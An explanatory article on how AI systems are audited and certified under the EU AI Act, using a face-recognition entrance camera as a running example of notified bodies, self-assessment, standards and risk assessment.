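# Auditing and certifying AI systems in Europe: independent assessors, public-private partnerships and testing centres

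## What are AI audits, certificates and risk assessments, and who carries them out?

An AI audit examines an AI system, or the organisation that makes or uses it, against requirements set in advance. A certificate is a written statement by an outside assessor that the system or organisation met those requirements when it was assessed. Makers of machinery, medical devices and radio equipment already worked with outside assessors under European product law when the European Union extended that arrangement to AI by adopting the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, in 2024. The Act's most detailed requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, which include hiring tools, some biometric systems and safety components of regulated products.

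"Audit", "certificate" and "risk assessment" have narrower meanings here than in ordinary speech, and specialists don't always use them consistently. For example, *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as an independent evaluation but later describes internal audits by a company's own staff.

### A camera at the entrance

Suppose a company runs an office building for two thousand employees and buys a face recognition system for the main entrance. A camera above the door films people as they walk up. Software converts each face into a list of numbers, compares it with the lists stored for every employee, and unlocks the door if the best match is close enough. A setting called the threshold determines how close the match must be. A stricter threshold keeps out more strangers but also locks out more employees.

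Under the Act's definitions, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the firm that develops the system and sells it under its own name is the provider, and the company that uses it at its door is the deployer. The definitions also separate biometric verification, a one-to-one comparison such as a phone checking its owner's face, from biometric identification, a search through a database of people. The entrance system performs biometric identification because it searches a database. The identification is remote because people take no active part in it beyond walking.

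*High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by the law firms Hogan Lovells and SRD Rechtsanwälte, reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines exclude identification from the high-risk biometric category when the person consciously participates, for instance at a door sensor. The camera in this example picks people out as they approach, so it falls inside the category.

### What assessors do, and whose side they are on

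Assessors take much of their vocabulary from a standard that two worldwide standards organisations, ISO and IEC, publish jointly (ISO/IEC, 2020). The umbrella term is conformity assessment, which means demonstrating that an object meets stated requirements. The object can be a product, process, person or organisation, and the demonstration can fail.

Testing means determining a characteristic of the object by a set procedure. For the entrance system, a tester might send five hundred volunteers past the camera in fixed lighting, half of them enrolled in the database, and count the enrolled people it rejects and the unenrolled people it admits. Inspection means examining the object, and it can rely on professional judgement where the requirements are general. An inspector would go to the building, look at the angle of the camera and the glare from the glass, and judge whether the guard at reception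 can override the lock in practice. Auditing means gathering information and evaluating how far the object meets requirements that the parties must settle before the audit starts. An auditor would ask the provider for its records on training data, talk to the engineers, and check that somebody ran the tests the provider reports.

None of these activities produces a certificate by itself. Somebody has to review the evidence, decide whether it is good enough, and issue a statement. If a provider vouches for its own product, the statement is called a declaration, while certification comes from an independent body. Accreditation is an authoritative body's confirmation that an assessor is competent to do a certain kind of assessment. ISO/IEC caution that the assurance carried by all such statements "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees".

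A risk assessment differs in that it need not have a pass mark. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, and a risk assessor estimates both for each thing that could go wrong. If the entrance system wrongly rejects one employee in a hundred, it turns away twenty people on a morning when all two thousand come to work. This harm is frequent but mild as long as a guard can let them in. It is more serious if the twenty are mostly the same people every day because the software works badly on faces of one skin colour, and worse still if the software also controls the way out in a fire. Letting in an intruder may be much rarer but have much more serious consequences. The risk assessment shows where strict requirements and long testing are justified, and conformity assessment then establishes whether the system meets the requirements.

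ISO/IEC also classify assessments by the assessor's relation to the object. A first-party assessment, such as an internal audit, is done by the organisation that supplies the object or by an outside consultant that it hires and whose work it controls. In a second-party assessment, the assessor has a user's interest in the object. The company that runs the building would be a second party if it tested the camera before buying it. ISO/IEC also count consumer groups and even regulators as second parties, because they look after users' interests. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the object.

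In this vocabulary, independence means freedom from another organisation's control, and impartiality means objectivity about the result. An assessor can be independent of a provider but not impartial, for example because it wants the provider to hire it again.

External AI auditors include certification companies, audit firms, researchers and civil society organisations, and some audit systems uninvited. Verma and colleagues cite the news organisation ProPublica, which found bias against defendants of colour in COMPAS, a program that the US justice system uses to predict reoffending. A company's own auditors have easier access to source code and training data. But Verma and colleagues report that outsiders do not find internal audits credible, partly because methods differ between companies and partly because the results are rarely shared outside the company.

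### The chain of trust

The company that runs the office building cannot judge most of this itself, so it relies on a certificate. That certificate is reliable only if several other bodies have done their work well.

The process starts with the AI Act, in which the European Parliament and the Council of the EU (which represents the member states' governments) set requirements for high-risk systems. These cover risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency towards deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The requirements are general and don't specify, for example, how many strangers a door camera may admit.

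Standards bodies fill in the detail. The European Commission sends a request to one or more of the three European standards organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, and their committees write the standards. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC does most of this work for the AI Act. According to the Commission, EU officials attend the committee's meetings but do not draft the text. The Commission reviews each finished standard against the law. In its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, the Commission explained that if it is satisfied with a standard, it publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. Publication gives the standard legal force through the "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities presume a provider following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers.

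This gives technical committees a good deal of practical law-making power, and few outsiders can follow their work. European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to secure more openness from the organisations that write the AI standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

In voluntary certification, an accreditation body vouches for the assessor. For example, according to BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001* page, the British accreditation service UKAS has accredited the certification company BSI to certify organisations for the way they manage AI. For the assessments that the AI Act reserves for outside bodies, a state authority has to approve the assessor. The *Notification* page of the Bundesnetzagentur, the German agency that approves assessors for radio equipment, describes the procedure. The authority verifies and designates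 the assessor, then formally notifies the Commission and the other member states, which is why approved assessors are called notified bodies. Every member state needs at least one such notifying authority. By default, Germany plans to use the authorities that already approve assessors for products such as medical devices and machinery.

The assessor then reads the provider's technical documentation, checks how the provider manages risk, and may test the system. For many high-risk systems, the law lets the provider do this work itself. If the assessment is successful, the provider puts the CE marking on the product. Under the Act, this marking is the provider's own indication that the system conforms, though buyers sometimes mistake it for an assessor's seal.

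Market surveillance authorities are national bodies that check products and AI systems already on the market. They can order a provider to correct a system or take it off sale, even if it has a certificate.

At the end of 2026, parts of this chain are still missing. The Commission requested the standards for high-risk systems in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026. By then the Official Journal listed one harmonised standard, and the rest were in preparation. The late arrival of national authorities and assessment frameworks also caused problems, according to a Council of the EU text of the 2026 amendment to the Act. The legislators responded by postponing the high-risk rules, which now apply from 2 December 2027 for the entrance system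 and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

### A certificate for the company, or for the camera

The provider of the entrance system may well already have a certificate to show its customer, most likely for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems published in December 2023. A management system is an organisation's own set of rules, roles and routines, not software. To grant this certificate, a certification body would look for things like a procedure for measuring error rates, a person in charge of it, and records that people use it, but it would not need to test the camera on anyone.

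So the certificate does not imply that the camera works, or that it meets the AI Act. A provider can follow its procedure faithfully, find that the camera does badly at dusk, write this down, decide that the risk is acceptable and ship the product. A management standard sets no error rate that would stop it. The certificate also has a scope, which may leave out the department or the product line that made this particular camera. (The inference fails in the other direction too, since a firm of three people with no management system to speak of could make an excellent camera.)

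The same limit applies to EN 18286, the one harmonised standard that exists under the AI Act, which covers the provider's quality management system (Article 17). It took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation. A provider that follows it gains a presumption of conformity for its quality management but still has to show by other means that its camera is accurate enough. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) introduces the standard with the words "This standard changes everything", which overstates its effect.

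Testing an AI system can reveal faults that a review of its paperwork misses. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) assessed software that reads emotions from faces for an interactive film. The original was no longer maintained, so they rebuilt it and worked through a catalogue of assessment questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The first round showed that the data held too little information on race and age to establish whether the software treated groups alike. When they tested the software while improving it, they found further faults in the documentation, the test procedures and the consistency of the software's performance. The improved version met the criteria for reliability and fairness, the two of the catalogue's six dimensions that they examined.

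This is one small system, assessed by the people who built it. In ISO/IEC's terms, the outcome is a declaration, and "self-certification" is close to a contradiction. But running the software revealed the extra faults, and an auditor of management systems isn't required to do that.

### Why a lift is easier

Face-recognition software in an entrance camera is harder to inspect than a lift. An inspector can check a lift's cable and brake against the load it was designed to carry, and another lift built from the same drawings will behave in much the same way. Its parts wear out in ways that engineers understand, so regular inspection catches most of the wear. Nobody wrote down the rules that the camera's software uses to distinguish faces. It derived them from examples, and its mistakes depend on which faces those examples contained. An assessor therefore has to test a sample of its behaviour,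 and results from a laboratory may not hold at a glass entrance that faces the low winter sun, or for a workforce older than the volunteers in the test. When the provider sends out an update, the software in use is no longer the version the assessor tested. The AI Act classes the more serious changes as substantial modifications, meaning changes that were not foreseen in the initial assessment and that affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose. Someone still has to recognise when an update meets that definition.

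### Explanations, and why people want them checked

Error rates show how often the camera fails, but not why it turned away a particular employee on a particular morning. Explainability is the degree to which people can understand how a system arrives at its outputs. Verma and colleagues distinguish it from transparency and auditability. Transparency is the availability of information about a system's design, data and use. A provider could publish every technical detail of the entrance system without helping the employee understand the rejection. Auditability is the capacity of a system to undergo systematic and independent evaluation. It does not strictly depend on explanations, because a tester can count wrong rejections without understanding why they happened.

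The company that runs the building has a reason to want explanations before it buys. Software that relies on employees' glasses may score as well in a short trial as software that recognises their faces, but it will stop working when they get new glasses. The employee wants to know whether there are grounds for complaint, and about what. An authority that receives the complaint has to find out whether skin colour played a part or whether the lamp over the door was broken.

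Buyers, users and authorities all need the explanation to be true, but the provider often supplies the explaining tool along with the camera. The tool might highlight the eyes and nose in the rejected employee's photograph, which looks sensible, when the software actually reacted to the frame of the glasses. How well an explanation matches what actually produced the output is called faithfulness. Nobody can judge faithfulness by looking at the highlighted photograph, and the provider has an interest in saying the explanation is faithful, so all three groups have reason to want an outsider to check.

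## Which AI systems must an independent body check under European law?

European law requires an outside check for only some of the AI systems it classes as high-risk. Providers of hiring tools, credit-scoring software and exam-marking systems assess their own products. An outside assessor has to examine biometric systems, at least for now, and AI in many products that already needed an outside check, such as medical devices. The Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, writes on its page about notification that providers must involve a notified body if a system is high-risk, but Article 43 of the AI Act, which sets out the procedures, contradicts this.

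None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. This amending law of 8 July 2026 entered into force on 27 July. The rules for the uses in the Act's Annex III, which include biometrics, education, employment, credit and policing, now apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in products that fall under the EU safety laws in Annex I apply from 2 August 2028. The amendment also rewrote the procedure for regulated products but did not change the procedures for Annex III uses.

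### Internal control

Under the internal control procedure in Annex VI of the Act, the provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17. It then examines its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Last, it checks that how it developed the system and how it will monitor it after sale match the documentation.

If the provider is satisfied that the system meets the requirements, it signs an EU declaration of conformity, attaches the CE marking and, for most Annex III uses, enters the system in an EU database. It must keep the documentation for ten years in case an authority asks for it, but nobody outside the company has to read it before such a request.

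Article 9 requires the provider to test the system before sale against measures and thresholds fixed in advance, but the provider chooses the thresholds, and Annex VI adds no test of its own. Under internal control, the provider of the entrance camera would therefore decide alone whether one wrong rejection in a hundred is good enough.

### Assessment by a notified body

Annex VII has two parts, and the provider submits an application for each. The first application includes the provider's quality management system, a list of the AI systems it develops under that system, and a declaration that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body. The declaration is meant to stop providers from applying to several notified bodies and choosing the most favourable decision. The notified body examines the quality management system against Article 17 and gives reasons for its decision.

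The second application concerns the individual AI system. The notified body examines the technical documentation and can ask for further evidence or tests. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself. It can also access the training data and, as a last resort, the model. It then issues a certificate or gives detailed reasons for refusing one. If the fault lies in the training data, the provider must retrain the system before applying again.

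After issuing a certificate, the notified body periodically audits the provider's quality management system. It can visit the premises where the provider designs and tests its systems, and may retest a certified system during those audits.

An AI system must meet the same legal requirements under Annex VI and Annex VII. Under Annex VII, an independent body also reviews the system's technical documentation and can refuse to certify it.

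### Which systems get which procedure

For points 2 to 8 of the eight points in Annex III, Article 43 prescribes internal control and gives notified bodies no role. These points cover critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration and asylum, and the courts and elections. For example, the provider of a system that helps officials examine asylum applications assesses the system itself. A system under point 1, such as a camera that identifies people at an office door, may need an outside assessor.

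Providers also decide for themselves whether a system in one of the eight areas is high-risk in the first place. Under Article 6(3), it is not if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. This exception never covers systems that profile people. A provider that relies on it must document its reasoning and register the system, but no assessor reviews the reasoning beforehand.

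Point 1 covers biometrics, meaning remote identification, sorting people by sensitive characteristics, and emotion recognition. For these systems, the provider can choose between internal control and a notified body if it has applied harmonised standards that cover the requirements, or common specifications, which the Commission writes when suitable standards fail to appear. The provider has to use a notified body if no such standards or specifications exist, or if it has applied them only in part. Where the Commission has published a standard with a restriction, the notified body checks only the restricted part.

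A provider can normally choose any notified body. For biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, a public authority takes the notified body's place, usually the data protection authority. For systems that EU institutions will use, the European Data Protection Supervisor takes this role.

| AI system | Who assesses it before sale | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as hiring or credit scoring | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
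| Biometrics, with harmonised standards or common specifications fully applied | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics in all other cases | A notified body, or a public authority for police, migration and EU institutions | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in medical devices, lifts, toys and other Annex I, Section A products | Whoever the product's own law prescribes | 2 August 2028 |
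| AI in machinery | Whoever the Machinery Regulation prescribes | New AI requirements due by 2 August 2028 |

### The standards that would change the answer

The European Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including conformity assessment. The standards bodies missed both deadlines. Even the standard they finished first, on quality management, was still a draft in October 2025, two months after the second deadline (*prEN 18286*, CEN-CENELEC, 2025).

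CEN-CENELEC adopted and published EN 18286 in July 2026 (on the 12th, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026)). Companies could buy and follow it from then on, but doing so had no special legal effect until 14 October 2026, when the Commission published the standard's reference in the Official Journal. CEN-CENELEC had announced the approval in *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) and expected the reference "later in 2026".

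According to the abstract in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the standard applies to any sector and is meant mainly for organisations that put high-risk systems on the market. Article 17, on which the standard is based, requires written procedures on matters such as design control, testing, data management and incident reporting, and a clear statement of who is responsible for what. The European Commission wanted a quality management standard that focuses on compliance with the Act, according to its *General FAQ*. The camera's provider may already hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, but that standard has no reference in the Official Journal and gives no presumption of conformity.

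Article 43 lets the provider of a high-risk biometric system forgo the notified body only if it applies standards or common specifications for the requirements on the AI system itself. The European Commission's request to the standards bodies identifies these requirements as Articles 9 to 15. EN 18286 isn't enough because it covers quality management, which is in Article 17. Until standards or common specifications for Articles 9 to 15 appear, every provider of a high-risk biometric system that comes under the new rules will need an outside assessor.

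Delays in standards therefore lead to more independent checks of biometric systems, which will probably become less common once the standards are finished. The legislators may not have minded this, since a detailed standard leaves a provider less room to be lenient when assessing its own system. But technical committees thus influence whether an outsider checks face recognition software, which strengthens the case for the European Ombudsman's request that the committees' work become easier to follow.

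### The entrance camera

Suppose the provider of the entrance camera plans to launch a new model in spring 2028. The camera performs remote biometric identification, so it falls under point 1 of Annex III. The provider could avoid this by having employees tap a badge and having the software compare each face only with the picture stored for that badge. The system would then perform verification, which Annex III excludes, and would need neither procedure.

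If the provider keeps the original design, it has to check which standards the Official Journal lists. By spring 2028, the list may cover accuracy, data quality, human oversight and the other requirements. A provider that has followed standards for all of these may assess the camera itself. If a standard is missing, or if the provider uses its own method for measuring accuracy, a notified body has to examine the camera.

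A launch in November 2027 would lead to a different result. The Act applies to systems already on the market only once their design changes significantly. According to the recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union, a type and model qualifies if at least one unit was lawfully sold or put into service before the deadline. The provider can then go on selling further units of that model for years without certification, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. These rules give providers a reason to launch early and leave the design alone afterwards, even though software ought to improve.

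The company that runs the office building can tell from the CE marking which route the provider took. If a notified body took part, its identification number follows the marking. A marking without a number means that the provider assessed the camera itself.

### AI inside regulated products

Annex I of the Act lists EU product safety laws in two sections. Section A now contains eleven, including those on toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it is a product covered by one of the listed laws, or a safety component of one, and that law requires a third-party conformity assessment of the product.

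The 2026 amendment narrowed both conditions. Under the official text, reproduced in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), AI used only for convenience, performance optimisation or quality control unrelated to safety no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A product that needs an outside assessor solely for a reason such as radio interference no longer meets the second condition.

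The provider of such a system follows the procedure in the product's own law. For example, if software that analyses medical scans needs a notified body under the medical device rules, that body also checks the AI Act's requirements in the same assessment. Under the amendment, the assessment must also cover the quality management system that Article 17 requires.

According to the recitals, not every high-risk system in a Section A product has to get an independent check, even though the need for one is part of the definition. Some product laws let manufacturers that apply harmonised standards choose a procedure without an outside assessor, as toy law has long done. When the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer keeps that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for the system. Otherwise the manufacturer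 must use an outside assessor, as with the entrance camera.

When a system falls under both a Section A law and Annex III, the Section A law's procedure takes precedence. This rule could apply to the entrance camera if it had a wireless link, because it would then be radio equipment. The amendment doesn't specify how closely the face recognition and the radio product must be connected for the rule to apply.

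Providers of these products may also be exempted from some of the AI Act's requirements where a product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases, and the overall level of protection must not drop.

The amendment took machinery out of this arrangement by moving it from Section A to Section B, which already contained fields such as civil aviation and where almost none of the AI Act applies directly. The manufacturer of a robot arm whose AI stops it when a person comes near, for example, will follow the Machinery Regulation of 2023 for both the requirements and the procedure. The Commission must add AI requirements to that Regulation that reflect those of the AI Act, including quality management and monitoring after sale, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on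 those written for the AI Act.

Some independent checks still apply to machinery after the move. The Machinery Regulation itself, as adopted in 2023, requires a notified body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". How strict the new regime will be depends mostly on requirements that the Commission has yet to write.

### What the certificate covers and how long it lasts

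The document a notified body issues under Annex VII is called a Union technical documentation assessment certificate. It identifies the provider and the AI system, gives the conclusions of the examination, and states any conditions on its validity. A certificate for the entrance camera would cover only that system for its stated purpose, even if the same quality management system covers the provider's other cameras. Under internal control, the provider makes a declaration but receives no certificate.

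Article 44 limits a certificate to four years for Annex III systems and five years for AI in Annex I products. The notified body can extend it for further periods of the same length, each time after a reassessment. If the notified body finds that the system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate, unless the provider corrects the fault within a deadline. Providers can appeal.

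If an update amounts to a substantial modification, the AI system needs a new conformity assessment, even if its four-year certificate is still valid and the deployer has not changed.

Suppose the camera's provider retrains the software on a larger set of faces, and the error rates change. Under Article 43, this is not a substantial modification if the system continues to learn after sale and the provider described the retraining and its expected effects in the documentation from the start. If the provider did not describe the retraining in advance, it must tell the notified body before making the change. The notified body then decides whether to supplement the certificate or require a new assessment. Under internal control, the provider alone decides whether a new assessment is needed, and it has a strong incentive to classify the update as minor.

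The deployer can trigger a new assessment too. If the office company altered the camera system so that it also recorded when each employee arrives and fed the results into performance reviews, it would probably change the intended purpose. Under Article 25 the company would then become the provider, with all the provider's duties. Under the 2026 amendment, the original provider would have to hand over documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access for testing.

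### Who can issue a certificate

No reliable figure is available for the number of notified bodies designated under the AI Act in December 2026, and websites that follow the Act give conflicting numbers. The official count is in NANDO, the Commission's public database of notified bodies, which shows the law and scope for which a member state has designated each one. The Bundesnetzagentur names no designated body on its notification page, but states there that designation became possible from 2 August 2025.

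The total number of notified bodies would be a poor guide to whether the camera's provider can find an assessor. The 2026 amendment introduced a list of codes that defines what each body may assess. Separate sets of codes cover the product laws, the three kinds of biometric system, and the underlying technology, such as systems that process text, or images and video. The entrance camera needs a body that is approved for remote biometric identification and competent in image processing, so new notified bodies for medical devices would not help its provider.

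The amendment is also meant to bring in assessors faster. A body that seeks designation under both the AI Act and a Section A product law can submit one application and go through one assessment, if the product law provides for this. A body designated under several product laws has to apply only once under the AI Act. By default, the authority that handles designations under the product law also handles the joint procedure.

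Notified bodies that already work under Section A laws can also temporarily assess high-risk AI in the products those laws cover, if earlier checks have confirmed their independence and competence. The recitals limit this power to 18 months from 27 July 2026, and the bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The rules for those products start on 2 August 2028, so the power can help manufacturers who want an early assessment but expires before anyone is required to have one. It doesn't cover biometric systems under Annex III.

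The Commission's AI Office is now in charge of assessing a high-risk biometric system before sale if the provider built it on its own general-purpose AI model, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border management. The same applies to systems built into very large online platforms. The Commission has to entrust the work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf, and the provider pays them directly. The AI Office therefore adds supervision, but the assessors still come from the same small pool of notified bodies.

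### Is self-assessment enough?

Before the Act was adopted, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor asked for third-party assessment of high-risk AI as the general rule, instead of self-assessment, in a joint opinion on the Commission's 2021 proposal. Their case is strong, because under self-assessment a company selling a hiring tool decides whether the tool is high-risk, sets the thresholds, reviews its own documentation and later judges whether an update was substantial. An error or a convenient assumption at the first step can go uncorrected, because the same people carry out every later step.

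The Act also leaves to self-assessment some uses where mistakes are hard to notice from outside. An employee whom an entrance camera wrongly turns away knows at once and can complain, but a job applicant whom a program ranks 212th out of 300 usually learns only that the company chose someone else. If applicants can't see a fault in the program and no independent assessor looked for it before sale, it may go uncorrected for years.

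Under the 2026 amendment, providers that consider their Annex III system not to be high-risk must still register it, but they no longer have to include a summary of their grounds. The legislators wanted to reduce paperwork. National authorities can still request the full reasoning, but outsiders such as journalists and trade unions have slightly less information than before.

Defenders of the present rules point to a shortage of competent assessors. According to the Act's recitals, third-party assessment should be limited "at least in an initial phase" because certifiers have their experience in product safety and Annex III systems pose different kinds of risk. Knowing how to test a pressure vessel, for example, does not obviously help an engineer judge whether a credit score treats women fairly. The EU's medical device rules have already required more assessments than notified bodies could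 complete in time, which is partly why the EU had to extend the deadlines in 2023.

This is a good argument for starting gradually, but a weaker one for leaving things as they are. Certification companies hire specialists when they expect customers. At present the Act gives them biometric systems to assess, and even the providers of those systems may return to self-assessment once the standards are ready. A company could reasonably decide that this market doesn't justify training a team and going through designation. The shortage of specialists then persists and remains the reason for not creating demand.

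The other practical objection is cost, which is a much stronger reason to exempt small providers than to exempt whole categories of use. The provider has to pay the notified body and wait for its assessment, perhaps again after each major update, and most European companies are small. But a fee that would hurt a firm of three people matters little to a vendor whose software screens applicants for a thousand employers. Article 62 of the Act already provides for lower assessment fees for smaller firms.

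Self-assessment can also work when people take it seriously. The researchers who rebuilt the emotion-reading software for the interactive film found real faults by testing it themselves. But they had nothing to sell. (Emotion recognition is also one of the biometric uses, so a provider of similar software that counts as high-risk would need a notified body under the current rules.)

The strongest argument for letting providers assess their own systems is that authorities can enforce the rules after sale. Market surveillance authorities can demand a provider's technical file and act on what they find, so a false declaration is risky. Fines for breaching a provider's duties go up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for smaller firms. On this view, authorities should concentrate on the systems that cause trouble, and paying assessors to read thousands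 of unproblematic files would be a waste.

That works only if the authorities have enough staff and start on time, and the early signs are not good. The Act's chapter on governance has applied since August 2025, but Germany's implementing law cleared the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the federal states, only in July 2026, according to *KI-MIG* (2026), an announcement by the TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing companies. The association, whose members would gain from more mandatory testing, welcomed the plan to concentrate AI market surveillance in the Bundesnetzagentur. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism of the Commission over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. The amendment promises the AI Office adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the funding is not yet secured.

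Under Article 43, the Commission can extend the notified body procedure to the other Annex III uses by delegated act, so the EU will not need a new law if self-assessment fails in hiring or credit scoring. The Commission has to consider how well internal control has prevented harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity to take over. It will have little evidence on how well internal control works until some time after December 2027, when providers start to sign declarations under the new rules.

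## How does an assessor turn a legal requirement into a risk assessment and a test?

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems contain almost no numbers. Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy", so the entrance camera's assessor, either its provider or a notified body, has to decide what level is appropriate for that door in that office building. The risk assessment comes first because it shows which errors matter and how rare they need to be. The assessor can then choose what to measure, set a limit, and work out how many trials are needed to show that the camera stays within it.

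### A risk assessment for the entrance camera

The legal text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page requires risk management to continue throughout the life of a high-risk system. The provider must identify and estimate the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, take measures against them, and repeat these steps when new information comes in.

The provider begins with the intended purpose. For the camera, this might be to recognise up to 2,000 enrolled adults who walk towards one lit entrance between 7 am and 7 pm, with a guard at reception, and unlock the door for them. Each detail limits what the provider has to test and what it can later claim. The Act also requires the provider to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, even if its manual forbids it. For example, an employer whose camera recognises every employee may well start recording when they arrive.

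The assessor next identifies the hazards, or the ways the camera could cause harm. A guide to testing biometric systems by ISO/IEC (2022) covers security, usability, human factors and privacy as well as error rates, and includes example risks. The camera might reject employees or admit strangers. Somebody might hold up a photograph of an employee or steal the stored face data, and the guard might stop paying attention because the camera is usually right. If apprentices under 18 work in the building, Article 9 also requires the provider to consider the effects on them.

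The assessor then estimates likelihood and severity. If ten strangers try the door each working day and the camera admits one in a thousand, a stranger will get in about once every hundred working days. The severity depends on whether that stranger is a lost courier or a dismissed employee with a grudge, and testing cannot determine it. Many assessors multiply likelihood by severity to rank the hazards, but a daily nuisance can then get the same score as a rare catastrophe. Article 9 partly guards against this by requiring the remaining risk to be acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole.

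Controls have an order of preference. The provider should first remove or reduce a risk through design, as far as this is technically feasible, then add safeguards against what it cannot remove, and also give the deployer information and, where appropriate, training. A warning in the manual is therefore no substitute for a design change that would have worked. With invented figures, part of the result could look like this:

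| Hazard | Likelihood and severity | Control | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera rejects an employee | 20 times a morning, mild | The guard checks a badge | A short wait |
| It rejects the same few people every day | Unknown without tests by group, serious | Training on more varied faces, a limit for each group | Smaller differences between groups |
| It admits a stranger | Once in 100 working days, possibly severe | A stricter match threshold | Fewer intruders, more rejected employees |
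| Somebody holds up a photograph | Rare, severe | Software that detects flat images | Masks and better fakes |
| The door stays locked in a fire | Very rare, catastrophic | An exit that opens mechanically | None from the software |

The third row shows why the provider cannot treat the hazards one by one. A stricter threshold sends more rejected employees to the guard, who then has less time to watch the door.

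Article 9 doesn't specify who decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Under internal control, the provider decides. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, point out that no major legal framework for AI puts a number on acceptable risk. They want a public authority to set the tolerable failure rate and the operating conditions, so that engineers only have to establish whether a system stays within them. This would separate the value judgement from the measurement and stop a provider from choosing a limit that its product already meets. However, the authority would need a number for every use, because a door with a guard, for example, can tolerate more errors than a door without one.

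The last step is monitoring. The camera's provider could ask the office company to report how many people the guard lets in by hand each morning, and investigate if the number rises from 20 to 40. The provider then uses what it learns to update the estimates.

Article 9 also limits the risk assessment to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information, so it mostly doesn't cover whether an employer should film its staff at the door at all.

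### Sixty-six checks, thirteen of them tests

A risk assessment covers one system, but an assessor also needs to know that no legal requirement has been missed. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) drew up a list for this purpose in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*. They combined seven principles for trustworthy AI from an EU expert group, such as human oversight, robustness and fairness, with four duties from the Act: quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. They divided these eleven requirements into 48 smaller ones and attached 66 checks, taken mainly from international standards, data protection law and an auditors' manual.

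Each check is either a control or a test. A control concerns a process, document or safeguard, such as whether somebody tracks software versions. A test measures how the system behaves. The list also states whether each check targets the data, the model, the organisation's processes, the final product or more than one of these. For the entrance camera, examining the training photographs for missing groups would be a test aimed at data and processes. Confirming that the guard can override the lock would be a control aimed at processes and the final product, although an assessor could also test this by timing an override.

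The tables contain 13 tests and 53 controls. Five of the tests concern robustness and two concern explanations. There are none for the requirements on human oversight, accountability, quality management and record-keeping. A system that met every control but failed all 13 tests would still pass 80% of the checks, so a buyer should not be impressed by a high overall score.

An assessor could complete even some of the tests just by reading the provider's reports. In one, the assessor examines whether adversarial testing "is conducted", and in another, whether anybody has tested resilience by deliberately introducing faults.

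The controls are still useful. Version records, for example, show whether a test result applies to the software on sale. The count is also a poor measure of effort, since a single test can take months while a control takes an afternoon. Buscemi and colleagues regard the two types as complementary. But like a certificate for a management system, the controls mostly show that a provider works in an orderly way.

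They applied the list to a system under development at Scania, the Swedish vehicle manufacturer. The system monitors messages between a vehicle's electronic components and raises an alarm if the traffic looks like a cyberattack. For this system, they used 43 checks (7 tests and 36 controls) and left out the requirement on social and environmental effects.

Some entries describe work that had been done. The developers had run early models under heavy simulated traffic, for example, and had attacked the system with manipulated messages. Other entries are still instructions that begin with words like "Ensure" or "Provide". The entry for performance evidence tells the engineers to provide the detection rate, the delay under heavy traffic and the robustness to noise, and the published table contains no measured value for any of them. The case shows that the list can organise an assessment of a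 real product, but it gives no information on how many attacks the detector catches. (It is also debatable whether Scania needs this assessment, because EU approval law for motor vehicles is in the largely exempt Section B of the Act's Annex I.)

### An assessment with measured results

The emotion recognition study by Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald does contain measurements. They used the *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a catalogue that Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues published in 2023, translated from a 2021 German text. The assessor first writes a profile of the application, covering its purpose and technical structure. The assessor then works through six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. For each one, the assessor begins by judging how much protection the application needs.

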